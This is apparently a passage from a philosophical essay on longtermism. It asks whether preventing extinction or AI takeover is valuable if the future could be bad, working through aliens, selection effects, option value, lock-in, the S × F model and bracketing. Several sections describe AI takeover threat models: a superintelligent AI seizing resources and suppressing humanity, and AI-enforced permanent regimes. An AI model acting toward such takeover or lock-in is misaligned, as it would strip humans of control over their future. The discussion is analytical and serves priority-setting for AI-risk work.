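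Another species might also evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell think this is more likely than not if only *Homo sapiens* dies out. This is compatible with Greaves and MacAskill's judgement, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, that the chance of humanity itself evolving again is minuscule, because a different animal could build the next civilisation. A pandemic that killed everyone might then delay civilisation on Earth rather than end it. Nobody can check the probability against past cases, since Earth has produced only one technological species so far.

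Aliens might settle the region of space that humanity would have reached. MacAskill and Trammell put the chance of this at about 50% if no intelligent life from Earth settles it first. The AI that caused the catastrophe might also build a civilisation of its own.

### How aliens change the value of survival

MacAskill and Trammell offer a formula for the effect of aliens. Let f be the expected value of the human future and f* the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. If there are no aliens, humanity can expect to achieve a share f/f* of what is possible. Now suppose that, in humanity's absence, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources that humanity would have used. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations would split these contested resources evenly, that both would use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. Humanity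 then takes resources from which the aliens would have produced a value of fA/2, and the share becomes

(f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2).

This is lower than f/f*. If f is 10% of f* and A is one half, the share falls from 10% to about 7.7%.

The formula subtracts the aliens' losses but omits humanity's, which on the same assumptions would be half of the contested resources. Subtracting both losses makes humanity's survival worth f × (1 − A), and the share falls to about 6.9%. The contested resources produce the same value whoever holds them, so survival adds only the value humanity creates with resources that no aliens would have used. If A is one half, averting extinction loses half of its long-term value.

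The same holds if the human future is bad (f is negative). If aliens would do as much harm with their resources as people would, human survival is still harmful, but only half as harmful as in an empty universe.

Maxime Riche, who has written a series of forum posts about alien civilisations, thinks this consideration lowers the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. In the formula f × (1 − A), a factor of ten requires A to be 90%. Riche says a bigger reduction would need new evidence that intelligent life is much more common than our best guess, for instance because it can arise around red dwarf stars, which live for 100 billion to a trillion years. The reduction would also be bigger if another intelligent species would appear quickly on Earth.

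### Why a pessimist might want humanity to survive

The formula for aliens assumes that they would use resources as well as people would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think aliens would probably use them less well. What we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so a human civilisation is more likely than an alien one to share those values. In their example, Ana thinks human settlement of space would be bad, so she should expect settlement by anyone else to be worse, which gives her a reason to think better of preventing extinction. Chris thinks human settlement would be good. For him, settlement by others could be bad or just less good, so it is unclear whether the prospect of it should make him think better or worse of preventing extinction.

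In their mathematical version, a human future contains an amount of good, V, and an amount of bad, D. If humanity dies out, a non-human civilisation appears with probability p. Its ratio of good to bad is r times the human ratio, and its total amount of good and bad is a times the human total, where r and a lie between 0 and 1. The table sets p, r and a to one half, purely for illustration.

| Good and bad in the human future | Net value of the human future | Net value of a replacement, if one appears | Value of averting extinction, allowing for the replacement |
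|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | −80 | −45 | −58 |
| 40 and 60 (Ana) | −20 | −25 | −7.5 |
| 60 and 40 (Chris) | 20 | −7 | 24 |
| 90 and 10 | 80 | 32 | 64 |

By Ana's estimate, averting extinction is still bad, but much less so than before. It would become good if the probability of a replacement, p, were above 80%. More generally, a pessimist should favour survival only if the replacement would be more than 1/p times as bad as the human future. For the extreme pessimist in the top row, averting extinction is bad whatever the probability, because the replacement is too small. It would be worth −35 even if the replacement were certain.

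Someone who gives Ana's and Chris's forecasts equal probability would value averting extinction at zero if nothing followed humanity, but at about 8 with the replacement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also conclude from their own rough estimates that people who are equally unsure between optimism and pessimism should become more favourable to preventing extinction. Someone at even odds can therefore favour preventing extinction without evidence about whether the human future is good.

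It does need evidence that humans are better than their replacements. If r is 1, meaning the replacement has the same ratio of good to bad as the human future, Ana's estimate becomes −15, Chris's becomes 15, and the average returns to zero. *Parfit Singer Aliens* argues that we have no good reason to expect humans to be anything but close to average among civilisations, and that even finding aliens would not give us enough data to change this. Human history is mixed evidence, since it includes both the abolition of slavery and the rise of factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report that several early readers expected their considered values not to depend on anything specifically human, which removes those readers' main reason for setting r below 1.

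Another problem is that a civilisation with strange values may care about things we consider neutral, and so create little happiness or suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that many alien civilisations would look almost neutral to us, but reply that a pessimist would still expect them to be worse than empty space. That makes E negative, but only slightly, so it does little to offset a very bad human future.

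The model also assumes that optimists and pessimists would rank possible futures in the same order. This may be false for a pessimist who mainly fears that people will fill space with conscious beings because they think life is good. Such a pessimist might prefer a civilisation with no interest in consciousness, which an optimist would consider a waste. Another species on Earth would also need millions of years to evolve, and by then it could reach less of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for this delay by suggesting a lower p.

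Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention one way a successor species might be better than humans. Intelligent ants, for example, might coordinate better than people and be less likely to build an AI they could not control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give such arguments little weight because the arguments rely on very specific guesses. The claim that humans would do better than an unknown species is less specific, but the evidence for it is not much stronger.

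### Suffering that humanity could relieve

The universe may already contain beings that need help. They might be animals on other planets, or things that people do not yet know they should care about, as most people once ignored the suffering of wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future people could help these beings, and that this matters most to those who see no value in creating new happy beings.

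Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a rough calculation for someone who counts only suffering. It assumes a 20% chance that such beings exist, and that future agents would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving those beings' suffering. In expectation, relief therefore takes up about 5% of the resources that go to altruistic or opposed aims. If altruistic aims receive 40 times as much as opposed ones, about 2.5% goes to creating new suffering. Humanity's survival would then relieve twice as much suffering as it created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the inputs wild guesses and the result an upper bound, since there might not be enough suffering to use all the resources set aside for relief.

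The result depends on the ratio of 40 to 1. At DiGiovanni's preferred ratio of 10 to 1, relief takes 4.5% of the resources and new suffering 10%, so survival creates about twice as much suffering as it relieves. The suffering created and the suffering relieved are equal at 21 to 1. The calculation also leaves out suffering that arises as a side effect of other goals, which many pessimists consider the main danger.

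### After an AI takeover

Unlike a pandemic or an asteroid, AI could remove humanity from power and then run a large civilisation itself. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. A superintelligent AI might gather resources for its own goals, then kill people or permanently suppress them. Or the leader of an authoritarian country might use AI to conquer the world and eventually hand power to an AI that shared the leader's goals. Either AI could copy itself indefinitely and rule for as long as the civilisation lasted. Many goals, such as building the grandest possible temples or doing research, would give the AI reasons to settle space and employ an enormous workforce. Nearly all the workers might be AIs, but their welfare would matter if they could feel.

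Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the case for AI safety holds even if the continuation of civilisation would be bad in expectation, because in the scenarios that safety work addresses, "there will be a long-lasting civilisation either way". Safety work aims to improve that civilisation, whether or not it would be better than nothing. The argument also appeals to people who see no value in adding happy lives to the world, because the future population would be large in both cases.

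To put this in symbols, let H be the value of the future under human control and M its value under AI control. Moving a small probability Δp from AI control to human control is worth

Δp × (H − M),

plus the value of any lives that the takeover would have cut short. H can be negative as long as M is lower. The table gives an example of each of the four possible cases, with H and M as the average welfare of a year and the same number of life-years in both futures.

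| Human-run future | AI-run future | Value of preventing an AI takeover (H − M) | Value of preventing an extinction that leaves nothing (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (0.5) | Worse (−0.2) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Good (0.5) | Better (0.8) | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bad (−0.2) | Worse (−0.6) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Bad (−0.2) | Better (0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Greaves and MacAskill's argument matters most in the third row. Someone who expects the human future to be bad should still try to prevent an AI takeover, although on the total view they would not try to prevent an asteroid impact that left nothing behind. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Lukas Gloor, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, as saying that work on extinction risk is generally unpromising for people who focus on suffering, with the same exception for work on AI alignment.

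In the fourth row, the AI's civilisation has zero value, as it would if the AI filled space with machines that feel nothing. A long-lasting civilisation would exist with or without the takeover, but the AI's would contain no welfare, so preventing the takeover would again be good only if the human future was good. The argument therefore requires an AI civilisation that lasts and contains suffering or happiness.

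It also doesn't cover every AI catastrophe. AI might help terrorists design a pathogen that kills everyone, or a badly planned AI might destroy humanity and then break down because nobody was left to run its power stations. Neither disaster leaves an AI civilisation behind. Suppose that a share q of the catastrophes prevented by safety work would have left an AI civilisation, and the rest would have left nothing. Preventing one is then worth H − q × M on average. With the numbers in the third row, this is positive only if q is above one third.

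Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the benefit depends more on whether the future is good or bad than their argument does. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If 10^24 people are still to come, every $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. This figure counts each future life as a gain, so it holds only if H exceeds M by the value of 10^24 good lives. If the AI's civilisation would be half as good as the human one, the benefit would be half as large.

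### Whether human control would be better

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think space settlement inspired by human values would be better, on nearly all moral views, than settlement by an AI with arbitrary goals. Such an AI would probably not care about the feelings of digital minds it used as tools, while at least some people would object if humans mistreated such minds.

This is a plausible reason to expect M to be lower than H, but only if the AI's tools can suffer. If they can't, the human future could contain much more suffering than the AI's, because people are more likely to create conscious beings deliberately and may do it badly. A near miss, in which an AI gets human values almost right, could also be worse than an AI with unrelated goals.

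Human values may not last either. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant argued that people will modify themselves and their descendants so much that future humans will probably be very different from us, and their future will be neutral in expectation. If so, H is about zero, and preventing a takeover is good only if the AI's civilisation would be bad.

Human control can also mean control by a dictator. An AI that obeys its owner prevents the takeover in Greaves and MacAskill's first scenario but makes the second one easier. They therefore recommend policy work to encourage cooperation between countries and companies, as well as technical research. In a footnote to MacAskill's repost of *Supplement* (2026), MacAskill and Trammell say the boundary between human-controlled and other futures is very blurry. They also deny that a loss of human control would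 make the expected value of the future roughly zero, and think some people should work on improving futures in which humans do lose control.

An AI that spread worthless structures through space would take resources from aliens who might have used them well, so its effect on the universe would be negative even if it felt nothing and tortured nobody. Suppose again that f is 10% of the best possible future and A is one half, and that the AI would take half of the contested resources. A takeover then does harm equal to 2.5% of the value of the best future. Human survival is worth 5%, so preventing the takeover is worth 7.5%, which is 1.5 times as much as preventing an extinction that leaves space to the aliens. For someone who expects both humans and aliens to do harm, all these signs reverse, and the AI does good by keeping aliens out.

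A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* thinks many AI catastrophes would be quite compatible with alien civilisations. In those cases the correction is smaller. Riche sees little difference in expected value between human and alien civilisations, but considers releasing a misaligned AI strongly negative because such an AI isn't typical of either.

### Which futures get saved

So far, we have assumed that the human future has the same value whether or not anyone had to prevent a catastrophe. This may be wrong because, as Trammell pointed out in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), a world that needs saving is probably in poor condition in other ways. If someone's efforts prevent a nuclear war, one must have been a serious possibility, and the world may be more inclined to violence than it otherwise seemed.

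MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the effect with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If humanity survives, the well-run world achieves 19% of the value of the best feasible future and the badly run one achieves 1%, or 10% on average. The risk of an existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one, or 20% on average.

Now suppose an intervention prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run is

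(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95.

The expected value of the saved future is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9% of the value of the best future. Preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth as much as it would be if we used the unconditional average of 10%.

The selection effect can also make the value of the saved future negative. If the badly run world were worth −2% instead of 1%, the average future would still be worth 8.5%, but the saved future would be worth about −1%. MacAskill and Trammell allow for this in another footnote, where they suggest that worlds with a high existential risk may also have a higher risk of threats and astronomical suffering. On some moral views, averting a catastrophe could then be bad even though the future is better than extinction in expectation. An optimist about the future as a whole therefore still needs to show that the futures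 saved by a particular kind of work are good.

The size of the effect depends on the numbers, which MacAskill and Trammell chose as an illustration. If the well-run world achieved 15% with a risk of 15%, and the badly run one 5% with a risk of 25%, the saved future would be worth 8.75%, not much below the average of 10%. The effect also depends on how the intervention works. The calculation applies to an action that removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds, because most of the catastrophes it prevents would happen in the badly run one. An action that cuts the risk by one percentage point in each world would save futures worth 10% on average.

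A high risk of AI catastrophe can be evidence that the future would go badly even if humanity survived, but this depends largely on why the risk is high. If the cause is reckless companies and governments that can't cooperate, those failings will probably also harm whatever civilisation survives. If the cause is the technical difficulty of aligning AI, even a well-run world could come close to disaster, and narrowly surviving would be little evidence that its future will be bad.

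MacAskill and Trammell give a related argument for expecting saved futures to be better than average. Nobody knows how much the best possible algorithms could achieve with a given amount of computation. If they could achieve a great deal, AI may reach dangerous abilities faster, which raises the risk of a takeover, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with each unit of computation. Worlds where someone had to prevent a takeover would therefore tend to be ones where civilisation can achieve more.

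They think the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, because it is unclear how closely efficient algorithms relate to either the risk or the value, but they call this debatable. Efficient algorithms would also let a bad civilisation create more suffering, so they increase the stakes without making the saved future more likely to be good.

If the risk of catastrophe is high now, it may stay high, and another catastrophe could soon end the civilisation that survived this one. A shorter future would reduce both the benefit of averting a single catastrophe if the future is good and the harm of averting it if the future is bad.

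## Whether later generations could correct a bad course

Human extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations can learn more about the future and decide not to continue if it looks bad. Someone unsure whether the future will be good may therefore still favour survival, because it leaves the decision to people who may be better placed to make it. The benefit of leaving the decision to them is called the option value of survival.

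Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2013. In 2014 MacAskill wrote that if humanity continues to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", and added that a much smaller population might be more realistic. Rozendal's *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (2019) quotes and criticises both. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the less drastic choice of staying on Earth. If nearly all future beings would live in space, staying would prevent most of the harm in a bad future.

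Economists use the same idea for ordinary decisions. *Option value an introductory guide* gives the example of choosing whether to preserve land or develop it. Development is irreversible, so waiting is valuable if new information might change the decision. Preventing extinction is like preserving the land, except that settling space may be as hard to undo as extinction. If so, survival keeps the choice open only until somebody starts to settle space.

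### How much a small chance of stopping is worth

Suppose the future is equally likely to be good (1) or bad (−1), so its expected value is zero. Suppose also that if it is going to be bad, there is a probability s that later people will find out early and stop, which brings its value to zero. The expected value is then

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.5 × s.

If s is 10%, the future is worth 0.05. The action in the running example then gains 5×10^11 good life-years, over a thousand times the number it saves among people now alive.

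The option to correct a bad course can also give survival positive expected value even when a bad future is more likely than a good one. If p is the probability of a good future, the expected value is positive when p is above (1 − s)/(2 − s).

| Chance that later people stop a bad future | Value of the future at even odds | Lowest probability of a good future at which survival is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
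| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 9% |

This could help someone whose probabilities of a good future range from 0.45 to 0.60. If s is at least 18%, survival is better at every probability in that range. But s is also a guess about the distant future, and if it could be anything from 5% to 50%, the comparison is still unsettled.

Later people might also end a good future by mistake. *The option value of civilization* proposes a rough formula that allows for this,

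P(good) × G × c − P(bad) × B × d,

where G is how good the good future would be, B is how bad the bad one would be, and c and d are the chances that future people let each continue. At even odds, with G and B both equal to 1, this comes to 0.5 × (c − d). If people would stop 10% of bad futures and 4% of good ones, the option is worth 0.03. If they would stop both equally often, it is worth nothing. Rozendal mentions the possibility that a small group could drive humanity extinct even though the future looked overwhelmingly good.

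The option's value is also easy to count twice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a perfect estimate of the future's expected value would already include it. Someone who arrived at even odds of a good or bad future after considering how later people would respond to bad news shouldn't then add extra value for their ability to respond.

### Why the option may be missing where it is needed

The option to correct a bad future matters only if the people living in it are both able and willing to change course. Rozendal argues that such people would rarely need to, because if they were wise, powerful and well coordinated, their future would probably be good anyway. On this argument, most bad futures come from people who have great power but lack wisdom or can't coordinate, and those people won't change course.

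Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection. They expect most of the harm in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions about space than people would today. Agents with good enough values to decide against settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly humanely.

To avoid a bad settlement, even well-meaning people would have to understand what settlement would be like, judge it by good values, resist the economic rewards and prevent everybody else from going. The last condition is hard to meet without a central authority. If a thousand groups could each launch a settlement, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrained would be about 37%.

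Stopping altogether would demand even more. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the last generation would suffer a serious loss, because much of what people work for depends on others continuing it after they die. Each generation can avoid being the last by having children, who then face the same choice. Handfield therefore expects that people will eventually have strong personal reasons to continue even though it would be impartially better for humanity to end. This problem is much smaller if stopping only means staying on Earth.

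Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the objection with invented numbers. In their example, someone is unsure whether, after ideal reflection, they would hold a view focused on preventing bad things or a balanced view that also values creating good ones. They are also unsure whether good or indifferent agents will control the future. The good agents have exactly the values this person would reach after reflection.

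| View after reflection | Who controls the future | Value without the option | Value with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | Indifferent agents | −100 | −100 |
| Focused on preventing bad things | Good agents | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | Indifferent agents | −5 | −5 |
| Balanced | Good agents | 100 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5 that still leaves it negative. The good agents remove a harm of 10, but the harm of 100 remains because the agents responsible for it don't care. If the indifferent agents would also stop when the future was bad, the option would be worth 28.75.

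### The model's estimate

In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that the value of the future had a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. The option to stay out of space was then worth 0.07. They consider this kind of option value fairly moderate, and stress that it depends on a person's moral and empirical views.

If the possible values of the future follow a bell curve centred on zero, perfect successors, who stopped every bad future and no good one, would add about 0.22. The model's estimate is about a third of that, which seems high if most bad futures are run by agents who would never consider stopping.

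Even so, 0.07 is a lot for someone who puts the expected value of the future at zero. If one unit stands for a wholly good future, the action in the running example gains about 7×10^11 life-years from the option alone. Option value can therefore determine whether averting extinction looks worthwhile to people whose estimates are close to zero. For convinced pessimists it only reduces the expected harm, since adding 0.07 to an estimate of −0.3 still leaves it negative.

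### When the option is worth more

The option is worth more to people whose uncertainty is mainly moral. Someone may expect kind and competent successors but be unsure whether any amount of happiness can outweigh torture. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a person gains a lot by leaving the question to those successors, who will have had more time to think. Someone who doubts that the successors will be altruistic gains nothing by leaving it to them.

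More time may not bring an answer, however. Rozendal notes that every known theory of how to rank populations has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, and expects no early end to the disagreement. Forecasts of the distant future will also remain uncertain for a long time. (Trying to narrow one's own uncertainty before acting meets the same difficulty.)

Successors may also reach an answer that the people who deferred to them would reject. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that even after careful reflection, humans might accept enormous suffering for enormous happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter would trust the option value argument more if the options preserved were their own rather than humanity's. Brauner and Grosse-Holz partly answer this concern by suggesting that successors who cared equally about three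 things, only one of which you value, might still produce more of it than you could, because they would know so much more.

In a passage quoted in the same essay, Lukas Gloor says that the simple argument leads people to act on suffering-focused views only in the case where doing so is least needed. Gloor thinks most expected suffering comes from futures that accidentally pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control. Gloor still thinks option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Even a careful civilisation would have some risks of suffering left to reduce, and it might discover that failing to act in the wider universe is worse than acting. But Gloor doesn't think this is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives only a small probability to views that value creating happiness.

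### How AI could remove the option

In the past, rulers died, their successors had different values, and inventions or invasions upset whatever they had built. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI as capable as people at most tasks could prevent such changes. A dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely by training an AI to enforce it and giving that AI control of the army and police. The government would also store copies of the AI in many places and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goal.

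Later generations might not want to correct a bad course. Most new beings would probably be AIs, and their designers could choose what they valued, so a dictator could rule a population that sincerely approved of the regime. The ruler could live indefinitely as a digital copy. In Rozendal's terms, later generations would then lose both the ability and the motivation to change course.

The decisive moment could come before anyone has the means to rule forever. In MacAskill's example, leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. About two-thirds would remain open, although luck rather than choice might determine much of that.

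The risk of early lock-in reduces option value. Suppose the future is equally likely to be good or bad, and later people would have a 50% chance of stopping a bad one but would need fifty years to learn that it is bad. Without lock-in, the option to stop it is worth 0.25. If lock-in has a 1% chance of happening each year, the option has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, and its value falls to 0.15. If the yearly chance is 3%, the option has a 22% chance of lasting that long and is worth about 0.05.

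Space settlement could prevent later generations from correcting a bad course even without a dictator. MacAskill thinks that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output might be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. DiGiovanni adds, in a passage that quotes Gloor, that vast distances would make it hard for separate civilisations to agree on preventing suffering. People on Earth could then discover that settlement was a mistake but be unable to call the settlers back.

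DiGiovanni also points out that an AI takeover could leave people alive but unable to correct a bad course, so wanting to preserve that ability doesn't particularly favour work against extinction.

### How AI could enlarge it

The same technology could make later generations better at correcting mistakes. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that AI advisers with good moral character could question a leader's aims, as a virtuous human adviser would, instead of simply serving them. This would improve leaders' motivation as well as their knowledge, which matters because knowledge alone doesn't make an indifferent leader care. But leaders who choose their own advisers may prefer obedient ones, and superintelligent advisers could tell them how to stay in power.

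AI could help most with coordination. MacAskill describes treaties under which countries build all their military and police AIs to obey the treaty, and check one another's systems to confirm it. Such a treaty could prevent any of a thousand groups from settling space before the others had agreed. It would need nearly the same powers of surveillance and enforcement as a permanent dictatorship, so whether it kept the choice open would depend on what it enforced and who could amend it.

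For this reason MacAskill recommends laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, started under interim agreements, and its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years. An expiry date helps only if the people in power respect it, and people who could otherwise rule forever would have much more to lose by stepping down.

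Some writers hope for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think through its moral questions before doing anything irreversible. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* argues that there may be only a short time to secure one, because humans could lock in poor values before AI becomes able to take over, or at about the same time. If so, people alive during the transition to advanced AI would have to protect the chance of a long reflection themselves, before they knew whether the future would be good or bad.

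## What each view recommends for work on AI risk

People who don't yet know whether the long-term future will be good can choose between kinds of work on AI risk. Some of this work aims to keep humanity alive, and some aims to improve what civilisation will be like if humanity survives. The value of the first kind depends much more on whether the future will be good or bad.

### Survival times flourishing

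In Forethought's *Supplement*, MacAskill and Trammell write the expected value of the future as roughly

S × F.

S is the probability that no event this century leaves the future with almost no value. F is the expected value of the future if no such event occurs, on a scale where 0 is the extinction of all Earth-originating life and 1 is one of the best feasible futures.

If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, to the expected value. Raising F by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, 8 times as much. Work on survival is still the better choice if a point of S is more than 8 times as easy to gain as a point of F.

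MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare the gains from closing the same fraction of the gap between each variable and its maximum. S is 20 points short of its maximum and F is 90 points short, so closing 1% of each gap raises S by 0.2 points and F by 0.9. The resulting gain in value from F is 36 times the gain from S. With other values of S and F that they consider reasonable, the ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801, and they settle on roughly 100.

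The highest ratio comes from setting S at 99% and F at 1%. Compared with the main example, closing 1% of the gap in F is then worth only about a third more, while closing 1% of the gap in S is worth 200 times less. This is because the gap in S is 20 times smaller (1 point instead of 20), and each point of S is worth a tenth as much because F is 1% instead of 10%.

### When F is zero or negative

MacAskill and Trammell assume F is positive, so raising S does good. The formula also works without this assumption. The table keeps S at 80% and varies F.

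| F | Value of one more point on S | Value of one more point on F |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| −1% | −0.0001 | 0.008 |
| −10% | −0.001 | 0.008 |

If F is zero, raising S adds nothing to the value of the long-term future, though a one-point cut in the risk of human extinction would still save 80 million people now alive in expectation. If F is negative, raising S does harm. Raising F is worth the same in every row. Someone who thinks F could be anything from −5% to 15% can therefore be sure that raising F does good, but not that raising S does.

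This model counts a future full of suffering as survival because its value is far from zero, so preventing one raises F. Suppose 2% of surviving futures are as bad as the best feasible future is good. Turning half of them into futures worth 10% as much as the best one would raise F by 1.1 points.

Many projects affect both S and F. If F is −10%, raising S by one point does 0.001 of harm, but a project that does this is still good overall if it also raises F by more than about an eighth of a point. A pessimist could support a project that makes survival more likely, provided it also makes the surviving civilisation slightly better.

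People can agree that a higher F is good and still disagree about what would raise it. Filling a galaxy with a trillion happy minds for each tormented one raises F if suffering and happiness have equal weight, but lowers it if no amount of happiness can make up for torment. Preventing cruelty to digital minds without creating more of them raises F on both views.

### Whether anyone can improve the future on purpose

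MacAskill and Trammell think that if the case for working on F fails, it is probably because the work is too hard. Most people want to stay alive, so a campaign against extinction can build on that desire. Few people care how a distant civilisation will use other star systems, and some may oppose good policies. For example, people may refuse to grant AI systems any rights because they would lose something by doing so.

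A single country or company can also do more survival work on its own, such as stockpiling protective equipment or paying for alignment research. Rights for AI systems and rules for settling space would need regulation, often by international agreement. Some of these problems will arise only after AI has become much more capable. AI systems may then do most of the work on them, and what people do now may be irrelevant. New fields take years to develop, so MacAskill and Trammell think work on these problems looks better if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) is at least three years away.

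They answer that risks from AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked intractable a decade ago. They also argue that problems rarely differ enormously in difficulty. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it, doubling them on a problem ten times as hard solves 1%. Solving 10% of the harder problem would then take about 1,000 times the resources, and they think few problems are that hard unless a solution is impossible or nobody has a plan for solving them.

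This is a reasonable argument about how much progress people can make once they know which direction to go. It does less to answer the doubt, raised by DiGiovanni and others, about whether anyone can tell if an intervention makes the distant future better or worse.

### Which kinds of work depend on the sign

For each view, the table gives the long-term case for four kinds of work. It leaves out benefits to people alive today except where noted.

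| View of the future | Preventing an extinction that leaves nothing | Preventing an AI takeover | Shaping values and institutions | Reducing s-risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in expectation | Very valuable | Good if human control would be better than AI control | At least comparable to survival, if feasible | Good, but often a lower priority |
| Bad in expectation | Harmful | Good if AI control would be even worse | High priority, if feasible | High priority |
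| Good and bad balance exactly | Worthwhile only for people now alive | Good if AI control would be worse than nothing | High priority, if feasible | High priority |
| No single probability | No verdict | Good only if human control is better on every reasonable estimate | Good only if its effects are clear enough | Good only if its effects are clear enough |
| Worst futures get extra weight | Good only if a wonderful future is likely enough | Good if AI control makes misery more likely | High priority, if it prevents misery | Highest priority |

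Whether the future is better than nothing directly affects only the value of preventing extinction, for example by stopping terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. The value of preventing an AI takeover depends instead on how a future under human control compares with one under AI control.

Shaping values and institutions includes preventing military coups that rely on AI, deciding how to treat digital minds and agreeing on rules for space. MacAskill and Trammell also include work to ensure that a misaligned AI would produce a somewhat better future if it killed everybody. The risk that AI will soon make one set of values or one government permanent makes this work more urgent on every view, provided people can tell which values or institutions are better.

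People who want to reduce s-risks can't simply support all work on aligning AI with human wishes. DiGiovanni points out that an AI with typical human values might spread life through space without preventing the suffering in it. A cruel ruler could also use an AI that reliably obeys. Partial progress on alignment could also make a near miss more likely.

DiGiovanni has more confidence in research on how AI systems with different goals can avoid destructive conflict. For instance, researchers look for ways that two systems with different standards of fairness could still reach a bargain. AI companies could also improve their security and internal checks so that a malicious person can't take over a powerful system. DiGiovanni suggests this may require only rough control over an AI's goals, whereas bringing the risk of misalignment close to zero may require a fundamental change in how companies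 build AI.

Broader efforts can backfire too. Persuading people to care about digital minds could make a future civilisation more likely to create them in huge numbers, some with miserable lives. Campaigning for suffering-focused ethics may provoke others to campaign against it, so that the two efforts cancel out. DiGiovanni therefore recommends arguments that open-minded people would welcome even if they reached a different conclusion.

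Protecting people now alive is valuable on every view that gives weight to their interests, but on the total view the value of saving everyone from extinction still depends on whether the long-term future would be good or bad. That uncertainty matters much less for AI harms that would kill or impoverish many people without threatening humanity's survival, because preventing them helps the victims and has little direct effect on whether there is a long future.

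### Bracketing

People who don't know whether the future is good often feel they should choose based on the effects they can judge. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this intuition into a decision rule. They start with Mogensen's choice between giving to Make-A-Wish and buying bednets, and simplify it to three affected parties. One child gains 10 units from the bednets, another gains 1 unit from a wish, and future generations either gain 50 units or, if resources run out, lose 100.

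If the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, the chance of running out is 30%, and the total expected value is 6. If the donor buys bednets, the chance could be anything from 30% to 80%, because saving lives may increase the population. The expected value then lies between −60 and 15, so we can't tell from the totals which donation is better. Bracketing sets future generations aside, which makes the bednets better, with a value of 10 units compared with 1 for Make-A-Wish.

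Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom it is clear which option is better in total, meaning groups where adding anyone else would make the comparison unclear. One option is better than another overall if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

In the running example, a person whose probability of a good future ranges from 0.45 to 0.60 might count only the 4×10^8 life-years of people now alive. Preventing extinction is then clearly worthwhile, but it is as cost-effective as the best health charities only if it costs about $40 billion or less.

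Even this verdict requires confidence that the work makes people now alive safer. Kollin and colleagues note that efforts to prevent extinction could backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. If a project on AI safety might equally well speed up dangerous AI, its effect on people now alive is also unclear, and bracketing gives no reason to choose it. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing generally favours work with near-term benefits.

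Bracketing can also fail to reach a verdict when an action helps one group and harms another. Suppose someone is sure that survival is good for people now alive and bad for the farmed animals born over the next few decades, but can't say which effect is larger. Preventing extinction is then better if we consider only the people and worse if we consider only the animals.

The main objection to bracketing is that it can rank options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues discuss an example with three options and two people, in which nobody has any idea how likely a certain event is.

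| Option | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare if the event happens | Bob's welfare if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

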